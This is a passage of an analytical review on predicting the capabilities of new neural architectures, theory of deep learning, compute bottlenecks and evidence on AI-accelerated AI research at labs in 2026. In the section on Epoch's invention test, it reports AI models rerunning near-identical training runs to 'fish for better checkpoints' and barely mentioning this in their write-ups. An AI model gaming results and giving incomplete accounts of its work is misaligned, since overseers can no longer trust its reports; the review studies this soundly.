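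Other searches have found gains that held in models larger than those used in the search. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 24 hours to combine known components in models with millions of parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting designs consistently beat Llama 3.2, a standard transformer, and the best two raised accuracy by 2.4% and 3.8%. *Composer* (Acun, 2026) reports gains of about 2% from a search without agents, with lower loss at every size from 350 million to 8 billion parameters. When Pepe and colleagues asked 20 agents to write new attention mechanisms instead of recombining old parts, the results nearly matched the best human designs on two tests of long inputs.

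Searches can be cheap when the models are small. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) lists total costs of $14 to $102 per task for 12 tasks, such as classifying images or heart recordings. In that system, a language model designs the set of candidates, and a conventional search program chooses among them.

### How much progress depends on architecture

None of these searches has found anything as important as the transformer, so it matters how much of AI's progress comes from architecture. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of overall software progress, which imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Such estimates usually combine the effects of better designs and better data.

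Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the contributions. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a factor of about 3,360 with three kinds of change:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
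| Other improvements they counted | 2.6 times |

Because these gains multiply, it is fair to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives the transformer 72%. However, nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a 2023 model, so the comparison extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions. Gundlach and colleagues add that the gap might narrow with better LSTM hyperparameters, which few people have looked for at scale.

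Progress can also seem rapid when nobody is inventing anything. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so if a laboratory trains the same kind of transformer on a bigger budget each year, its measured efficiency will rise by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but will not rise at all when the baseline is a plain transformer.

In the transformer era, data seems to have mattered more than architecture. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Architecture accounts for only part of the 3.7, because the recipes also include training methods and hyperparameters.

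The two studies are compatible, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and Patel and Han started their comparison two years after the transformer appeared. Together, the studies suggest that one architectural change made a very large difference and that later ones added fairly little to efficiency. But Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered, since much of it made larger training runs possible, a benefit their small experiments could not measure. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity for lower-quality text.

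Architecture may be becoming more important again. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), attributes most algorithmic progress to data but points to larger design changes at big laboratories, such as DeepSeek's compressed form of attention. Epoch AI thinks data and scale-dependent designs both matter, but that neither fully explains the measured progress. These studies cover little or none of the period since early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, according to Cotra and Denain. The loss curve alone does not show whether a new architecture was responsible.

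### How blind the trials were

The automated searches, unlike the human histories, provide a controlled test of how much prior knowledge helps. Liu and colleagues repeated their search without the profiles of scientific fields, using the same language model and number of turns (80). They scored each design by its average improvement over the baseline on three kinds of test, in units of typical variation. The full team's best design scored 1.04. Without the profiles, the best score was 0.54, and the search found nothing better after turn 22. When the agents kept their profiles but lost their private notes between turns, the best score was 0.56. Each version apparently ran only once, so luck may explain some of the difference.

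The steps that led to the winning design also look more like reasoning than random variation. An agent with a background in linear attention proposed the second memory, drawing on a recent paper by human researchers. Another changed how the model learns what that memory represents, and a third, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled its updates. The next version updated the original memory first, which improved text prediction but weakened retrieval and reasoning. A fourth agent inferred that the order was wrong and reversed it. None of the agents could have known the effect of the order without the failed run.

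*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent's work on an unusual image model over about ten weeks. The agent tested roughly 100 ideas, one at a time, using 2,400 GPU hours. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The agent then tried dozens of ideas with little improvement. Progress resumed after the researchers gave it access to published papers, although they changed other things at the same time. The final design did well on small images but remained below the state of the art on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

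Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the agent's caution on their own rule, which discarded any change that did not immediately beat the current best. Under that rule, an idea that needs two changes to work is discarded after the first. Liu and colleagues' agents could build on a disappointing result, and they reached their best design that way.

Even in Xu and colleagues' search, the largest of the three, a language model traced about half of the design ideas to a library of human research papers. Both human and AI researchers have usually known which part of a design to change, and they often had a sensible guess about how to change it. That knowledge reduced the number of trials, in some cases to a few dozen or fewer, but they could rarely predict from it how large the gain would be or whether it would last at a larger scale.

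## Whether a predictive theory is possible

Researchers may be unable to calculate what a new design will gain because the theory is still young, in which case premise 1 of the sceptics' argument will hold only until the theory matures. It may also be that no such calculation exists, and then the premise will always hold.

### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging and proposed calling it learning mechanics. During training, gradients move a model through the space of possible weights, much as forces move objects through physical space. Researchers know the equations of this motion exactly, because they wrote the training program, and they can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues therefore think the difficulty comes from complexity rather than missing information.

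They offer five lines of evidence. One is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. The neural tangent kernel gives one kind of solution, and deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, give another. Take the smallest case, a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and has to learn to multiply by s. If both weights start small and equal, their product u = ab changes over training time t according to

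du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. Starting from 0.001, it gets halfway to s after 1.9 units of time if s is 2, 3.5 if s is 1 and 6.2 if s is 0.5. In a larger linear network, s is the strength of a pattern that links inputs to outputs. The network learns the strongest patterns first, each in a fairly sudden jump. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

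The second line of evidence comes from limits such as infinite width, where the behaviour of single neurons averages out, as the motion of single molecules does in the ideal gas law.

The third is that some measured quantities follow simple laws. Scaling laws are the best-known example. Another law concerns sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. When researchers train a network on all its data at every step, with learning rate η, the sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and stays there. The value 2/η is easy to explain. In a direction with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance to the lowest point by 1 − ηc. If η is 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so the weights overshoot but end up closer. A curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so they end up farther away after every step. The boundary between these cases is 20, which is 2/η. Theorists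 have also explained why training stays near this boundary instead of breaking down, but not why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place.

The fourth line concerns hyperparameters and includes μP. Theorists can also explain why, under the simplest training method, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step while halving the number of steps leaves the path of training almost unchanged.

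Very different networks often behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well on images when they have the same compute, data and training recipe. Networks' internal representations also seem to become more alike as the networks improve, although the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

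Simon and colleagues find this encouraging, since a theory of shared behaviour can ignore most details of a design. It is less encouraging for a laboratory choosing an architecture. The laboratory wants to know how the candidates differ, but a theory that ignored those details would predict much the same result for every serious one.

### Averages and abilities

Simon and colleagues concede that no framework can yet predict scaling exponents robustly across realistic settings, though they see progress in the derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues. Predicting these exponents is one of ten open problems that they expect a theory to be able to solve within the next decade.

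Even solving all ten problems might not let anyone predict whether a new model can follow five cups. Learning mechanics is meant to describe coarse averages such as loss, and what usually happens, with no guarantee for the worst case. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology. They assign a model's capabilities, personality and goals to what they call psychology, and place learning mechanics furthest from it. They hope a mature theory will guide the design of models, but the concrete goals they list are reducing hyperparameter tuning, developing tools for designing datasets and providing foundations for safety work.

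So learning mechanics could succeed on its own terms and premise 1, which is about capabilities, could still be true.

### The critics' case

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who posts as LawrenceC, responded to the paper within weeks in *Quick Paper Review*. Chan thought the paper's case that some theory will emerge was stronger than its case that the theory will be broad or useful. In Chan's view, the field has so far mainly explained facts that experimenters had already found. That is much easier than forecasting, because a theorist who knows the answer can keep adjusting the assumptions until they produce it. Chan accepted μP as an exception, but noted that engineers can also get such rules by experiment or from a rough calculation. The engineers Chan had talked to did not find academic theory useful for large language models.

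Simon and colleagues expected most of these objections. They agree that theory plays little part in daily practice, but argue that "local theories" of single components can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole model. Their examples are scaling laws, μP, some newer training methods, and a way of tracing a model's outputs to its training examples. They also respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory. They say that the successes that need explaining are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that most major sciences took decades too.

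Some existing theory does more than explain known results. Researchers can test μP by training new models, and Cagnetta and colleagues did not fit their exponent formula to the learning curves.

Chan softened the verdict a few days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had remembered μP as the work of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but on rereading found that it built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals pass through networks with random weights. A line of research that accumulates results and makes confirmed predictions is better evidence of future success than one person's achievement. Chan still considers the strong version of the claim "far from established". In that version, theory would explain why trained networks do well on new data, which features they learn and, most important for forecasting a new architecture, why particular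 architectural choices work.

### A theory of data

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* drew a different lesson from the field's weak record, arguing that if a sophisticated theory of learning works so poorly on the leading models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. The commenter made a comparison with materials, where almost anything can behave like a gas, but the strength at which a piece of metal breaks depends on the particular piece. Learning theory has mostly found general results, like those about gases. Writing Ruby code is clearly more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive that from the three loss functions.

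A 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Chan discusses in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, supports the commenter's view. It showed that ordinary networks can learn completely random labels for their training examples. A network trained this way can only guess on new examples, while the same network trained on true labels does well. The architecture and the training rule are identical in both cases, so a theory that used only those two things would make the same forecast for both and be wrong about one.

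Chan was not persuaded that data is the whole answer. The learner matters too, because a rock cannot generalize from any data. The failure of one kind of theory also does not show that another will succeed, or that a satisfying explanation exists. Simon and colleagues respond to the same objection by saying that the field needs both theories, and they count the study of data as part of learning mechanics.

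Some earlier results support this. The numbers in the exponent formula come from text. In Merrill and colleagues' explanation of why expressive models scale better, the crucial unknown is ε, the share of tasks in ordinary text that an architecture cannot express. Calculating ε requires a description of text as well as the architecture, and nobody has a good enough description of text.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

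Three results from mathematics and computer science might seem to rule out a predictive theory. David Wolpert proved one of them, a no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Under this theorem, every learning method gets exactly 50% of unseen examples right on average, across all possible ways of giving each example one of two labels.

There are eight strings of three bits, so there are 2^8, or 256, ways to label each of them 0 or 1. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of six strings. Four of the 256 labellings agree with those six labels, one for each way of labelling the last two strings. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets both right in one labelling, one right in two labellings and neither right in one. Averaged over the four labellings, any learner, including a transformer, therefore gets half its predictions right, the same as random guessing.

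The theorem depends on giving every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings are patternless. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Fewer than one random string in 10^29 can be shortened by even 100 bits. They also prove a version of the theorem about loss. For n random labels of two kinds, and a model that a program of K bits can describe, the average loss is almost certainly no lower than about

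ln 2 − K·(ln 2)/n

With a million random labels and a model of 10,000 bits, the lower bound on the loss is 0.686, while guessing gives 0.693. A model can beat guessing on random labels only by storing them, and large networks have enough capacity to do that.

Labels in real datasets have structure that random labels lack. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress real labels far below the size that random labels would need. They also converted tables of data, including records of airline delays, into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks learned the data well enough for a mathematical guarantee of better-than-chance accuracy on new cases. Even language models with random weights assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones.

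The theorem therefore rules out forecasts that use the architecture but assume nothing about the data. It does not rule out first-principles predictions, which start from the architecture, the data and the training rule.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

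No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program solves the five-cup puzzle for every list of swaps. Suppose such an algorithm existed. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then solves the puzzle by simple bookkeeping. The new program solves the puzzle if M stops, but never reaches it if M runs forever. The algorithm could therefore determine whether M stops on w, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs.

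*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the theorem to AI by treating a model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that nobody can verify whether a general AI system is aligned, meaning it behaves as people intend. Someone could make the same argument about capabilities.

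An objection based on Rice's theorem would be weak, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. Theorists can still determine whether particular programs, or large families of them, have a given capability. For example, they have proved that a linear recurrent network with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and argues that Rice's theorem does not in general apply to traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine has them is not necessarily impossible.

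Real models are also finite. A transformer that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible inputs, and it always finishes computing the next token. Questions about its next-token outputs are therefore decidable, because in principle someone could check every input, although doing so would take far too much computation to be practical.

Rice's theorem also gives no reason to prefer experiments to theory. No finite number of tests can show that a program is right on infinitely many inputs, so if the theorem made capabilities unknowable, building the model and testing it would not help either. Testing works because people accept an estimate of how often the model succeeds. For example, if a model follows 100 swaps correctly 95% of the time, an engineer who tries 1,000 random puzzles will usually get an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of that rate. A theory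 could aim to predict the same kind of success rate.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is a more direct threat because it concerns whether shortcuts exist. A process is irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps faster than carrying out all the steps. If training were irreducible in every respect that matters, premise 1 would be permanently true.

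Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Wolfram conjectured that most of those with complex behaviour are irreducible. Rule 110 can carry out any computation. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld say it is the only one of the 256 they know to have been proved irreducible.

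Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a forecaster who needs less detail can do better. They studied rule 146, a cellular automaton that produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells in threes and recorded a 1 only if all three cells were 1. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond exactly to one step of rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. An isolated run of nine groups recorded as 1 therefore loses one group at each end every three steps, shrinking to seven, five, three, one and none. A forecaster can predict that the run will be gone after 15 steps without following the 27 cells.

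They found some simplification of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nobody has proved rule 146 irreducible and their predictable description of rule 110 is trivial. That description records only whether the block 01010 appears, which it never does after the starting row. But they also describe an automaton that runs rules 110 and 128 side by side, which is irreducible as a whole although half of its behavior is easy to predict. So irreducibility in detail does not rule out useful forecasts.

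Physics depends on being able to predict how a whole system behaves without predicting each of its parts. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10^25 air molecules. The path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the pressure in the room is still easy to calculate.

Loss seems to be a predictable average, as pressure is, at least for familiar designs. Marin accurately forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model using far less compute than the run took, which would have been impossible if the loss were irreducible, meaning that it could be found only by doing the full run. Abilities are harder to predict. A success rate over thousands of problems is also an average, but Lourie and colleagues found simple trends for only 39% of the tasks they examined. Nobody appears to have proved that any particular ability is irreducible, and there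 is no known general way to tell which abilities are predictable.

### Whether AI could find the theory

If hard mathematics were the only obstacle to a predictive theory, AI might soon remove it. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a large table with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and the new proofs show that this is impossible for the permanent. Both proofs come with versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. OpenAI has also announced solutions to hundreds of open problems, according to the blog 4gravitons.

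Theorists have already stated several questions about architectures precisely enough to attempt a proof. One is whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which would settle whether the limit on transformers is real. Another is whether μP's rule for the learning rate holds for networks in general. Engineers could use the answers to understand more about what designs cannot do and how to tune them, but not to predict what a design will learn from a trillion words of text.

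Nobody has yet stated a theorem whose proof would let us predict a new architecture's capabilities before it is tested. Mathematicians had an exact statement of VP ≠ VNP for more than four decades before they had a proof. By contrast, Simon and colleagues list as open questions what a theory of natural data would look like and how to define the features a network learns.

Past successes also suggest that finding the right description is often harder than the mathematics that follows. Once Cagnetta and colleagues had chosen two statistics of text and the idea of a horizon, they derived the exponent in a few lines of algebra. Yang's general proofs about wide networks are long, but Chan points out that a simple model of linear layers gives much of the same scaling rule.

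AI systems might find good descriptions too. Experiments on small networks take little compute, researchers can measure every quantity inside them, and a program can check a proposed law against thousands of training runs. Agents that design architectures already propose mechanisms and learn from failed runs. But a law that fits every known architecture may fail for an unfamiliar one, as the additive scaling law failed outside the range of its data. Researchers would have to test the law on designs that were not used to find it, so even a successful theory would need many experiments before anyone could rely on it instead of testing.

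Simon and colleagues thought AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expected human experts to stay involved. They wrote this before that autumn's proofs, which make their forecast less convincing when applied to proving theorems. The proofs are much weaker evidence about whether AI can decide which theorems are worth proving.

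## What reliance on experiments means for the pace of progress

If nobody can calculate what a new design will do, researchers have to test it. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion conclude that progress therefore cannot suddenly accelerate, which follows only if three other assumptions are true. The first is that tests depend on something laboratories cannot quickly get more of, which in practice means chips. The second is that more researchers, or cleverer ones, could not learn much more from the same chips. The third is that laboratories are already near the limit of how fast they can learn from their chips, since a limit at 100 times today's pace would still allow a sudden acceleration.

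The assumption about chips is the safest, because new factories take years to build. A laboratory can move chips to research from other work, such as serving customers, but it has a limited number to move. The other two assumptions are about quantities, and a simple mathematical model shows how much the conclusion depends on them.

### How much extra researchers can add

Let K be a laboratory's experiment compute, the computing power it spends on testing ideas. Let L be its research labour, which is all the thinking and programming that people and AI systems do there. Both are 1 today, and so is research output, Y. One simple formula makes compute a bottleneck:

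Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

Suppose AI raises L to 100 while K stays at 1. Output rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. Even with unlimited labour the 0.5 for compute remains, so output can never exceed 2. Another formula is just as simple:

Y = √(K·L)

Here the same increase in labour raises output to 10, and there is no ceiling.

Economists describe the difference with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ% more chips per researcher. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and output has a ceiling if either stays fixed. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. The bottleneck formula has a σ of 0.5 and the square root has a σ of 1. Both belong to the same family:

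Y = (0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

(The square root is what this formula approaches as ρ goes to zero.) The table shows output for three values of σ when K stays at 1:

| Research labour L | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 15 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | Unlimited |

Compute is a bottleneck in both of the first two columns, but progress can double in speed in one and become 32 times as fast in the other, which is close to the factor of about 30 in Forethought's essay. At 32 times today's pace, a year of progress would take about 11 days. So someone can accept that experiments limit research and still expect a very sudden acceleration.

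The middle and right-hand columns are also hard to tell apart early on. With ten times as much labour, output is 2.8 in one and 3.2 in the other, and no measurement of research speed is nearly precise enough to distinguish them. A laboratory's research could therefore become three times faster without anyone knowing whether its speed has a ceiling.

### When a speed-up becomes an explosion

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, puts a formula of this kind into a model of self-improvement. If A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, it grows at the rate

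dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

F is research effort, which depends on compute and labour in the same way as Y above. The constant θ sets the overall speed. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of the AI, so L grows with A.

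An explosion, in this model, means that the growth rate itself keeps rising without limit. The condition for it depends on σ. The last column uses invented values, φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, with equal weights on compute and labour:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so no explosion |
| σ exactly 1 | φ + λ/2 > 1 | 0.9, so no explosion |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3, so an explosion |

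When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. A software-only explosion would then require φ to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Sceptics can therefore argue that a software-only explosion almost certainly cannot happen when σ is below 1.

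However, the argument is about growth that never stops accelerating. A laboratory with a σ of 0.83 would not sustain that kind of growth, but for a while it could do research many times faster than today, which would be sudden enough to worry most people who are concerned about the pace of AI.

### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade, so the amount of compute that laboratories bought per employee contains information about σ. The estimating equation is

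ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2.58, compute per employee rises about sixfold. If σ is zero, it does not change at all.

With 27 yearly observations, the estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labour good substitutes and remove the ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory can afford, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. These experiments have become more expensive over time, even though compute has become cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not speed up progress unless the number of experiments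 also increases.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large a test has to be. Premise 2 of the sceptics' argument also leaves that technical question open, so the economic estimate cannot settle the dispute until someone answers it.

The data are also weak, for reasons that Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. No laboratory publishes its experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the estimate of zero. If the ratio never changes, every laboratory could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and nobody can learn from such data how research responds when that number changes. The headcounts also mix researchers with sales staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements.

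Other papers choose a value instead of estimating one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of research and development spending in American data. A hundredfold increase in labour would then multiply output by about 25. But the 70% figure covers research of every kind, and the formula sets σ to 1, which rules out a ceiling on output from the start.

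*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines a different bottleneck, the research tasks that only people can do. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more copies of its AI, while greater capability reduces the number of tasks that still need a person. Because the tasks are complements, extra copies cannot make up for the tasks that AI cannot do. If people must still do two days of a ten-day project, AI that did the rest instantly would make the project only five times faster. The paper's model omits the compute used for experiments, but the paper notes that this compute could be a strong complement to labour and so hold progress back.

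### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly reply that a better researcher needs less compute to learn the same thing, for example by running smaller experiments. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from training runs that each use a thousandth of the compute of its largest run, it can do 1,000 of them with the compute that the largest run would take.

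Small runs cannot show everything about an architecture, as MiniMax found with its hybrid, and Josephson argues that the largest gains appear only with a lot of compute. An AI system doing the research would face the same difficulty, because however capable it was, it could not extract information that a small run does not contain. It might design a better small test, as MiniMax's engineers tried to do, but it would still need some large runs to check whether the test predicted their results.

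In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can extrapolate from experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. This is a one-time gain if the fraction stays the same, and it doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion can happen. For small experiments to keep accelerating research, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from them.

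Researchers can also choose their experiments more carefully. If one idea in 50 works and a laboratory tests them all, perfect judgement would let it make the same progress with a fiftieth of the compute. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several AI models run their own research loops without internet access, and found that they differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. This is direct evidence that better researchers get more out of the same chips, at least in small experiments, though none of the models found a fundamentally new method.

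More efficient code may not increase the number of experiments a laboratory can run. If a program runs twice as fast, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the old size. But it will probably also use the program to train a model twice as large, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest model, it can run only as many as before. Improvements that apply only to experiments avoid this problem. For example, if bugs ruin a quarter of all runs, an agent that catches every bug beforehand gives the laboratory a third more results.

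Experiments take time as well as chips. If a full-scale training run lasts three months and each design depends on the results of the last, a laboratory can complete four rounds a year, however fast its researchers think. Small runs that finish overnight allow hundreds of rounds. The speed of the cycle and the computing power it uses therefore both depend mainly on how often researchers need a full-scale run.

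### Research speed inside the laboratories

Until 2026, people debated this without having seen AI do much research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a laboratory where agents already did a large share of the work. By mid-August, agents put in 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

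An incident that summer suggests that researchers already had more experiments to run than chips to run them on. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning work fell by 59%, but researchers reassigned about 85% of the freed chips to other models. The figures don't show how valuable the replacement experiments were.

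OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents, rather than from better agents.

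Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that agent use at OpenAI had grown about tenfold since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This pattern could result from a compute bottleneck, a shift to fewer but larger experiments, or agents that mostly wrote code of little value.

In a survey for the November report, the median researcher was willing to lose 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, rather than go without frontier coding agents. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do as much as the full team without agents, each person does about 1.7 times as much work with agents. Under the square-root formula, that would speed up research by only about 30%. The question was hypothetical, though, and people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them.

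Evidence from Anthropic suggests a much larger effect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks investigating with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

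These numbers are less certain than they look. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that the data also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgement about causes.

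In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. If training compute and software normally each contribute half of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Under the square-root formula, that takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that the internal models speed them up about 12 times.

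As a rough check, the formulas above imply that 12 times the labour with no extra compute multiplies output by 1.8 when σ is 0.5, 3.0 when it is 0.83 and 3.5 when it is 1. Cotra's range of two to three fits a σ of 0.83 best and would rule out a ceiling of 2, if the staff's estimate is right. But the factor of 12 is for Anthropic, and the answers at OpenAI, a close competitor with similar tools, imply only 1.7. I doubt the true values are that far apart, and self-reports are the least reliable part of both calculations.

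Google DeepMind saw no comparable change. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or measures, but together they make DeepMind's experience weak evidence for either side.

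### A test of invention

Measurements of a whole laboratory cannot separate the effects of good ideas from those of good engineering. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to separating them. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model in the test had 3,000 GPU hours for experiments and no internet access.

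On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The part of its method that counted under the rules achieved 15% at equal training time. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Picking the best of many runs can make a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a typical spread of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will be nearly two points above the average. The write-ups barely mentioned the reruns, so people had to check every result.

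More compute would probably not have helped much, because the models used the compute they had poorly. The quality of the research limited progress in this test. That is a reason to doubt that AI will soon take over the work, but it doesn't suggest that chips will limit AI once it does. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still didn't fully match it, so carrying out a known idea was also hard for them.

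The test covers one method and a few attempts, and it concerns training rather than architecture. Its result is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people still choose the direction and agents do much of the remaining work.

### Why trial and error can be fast

A field that works by trial can advance without waiting for theory. Each trial needs only a proposal, a program that runs it and a score, and machines can now supply all three. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague instruction. The automated architecture searches of 2025 and 2026 worked in the same way. For this reason, Patel treats the lack of theory as a reason to expect fast progress.

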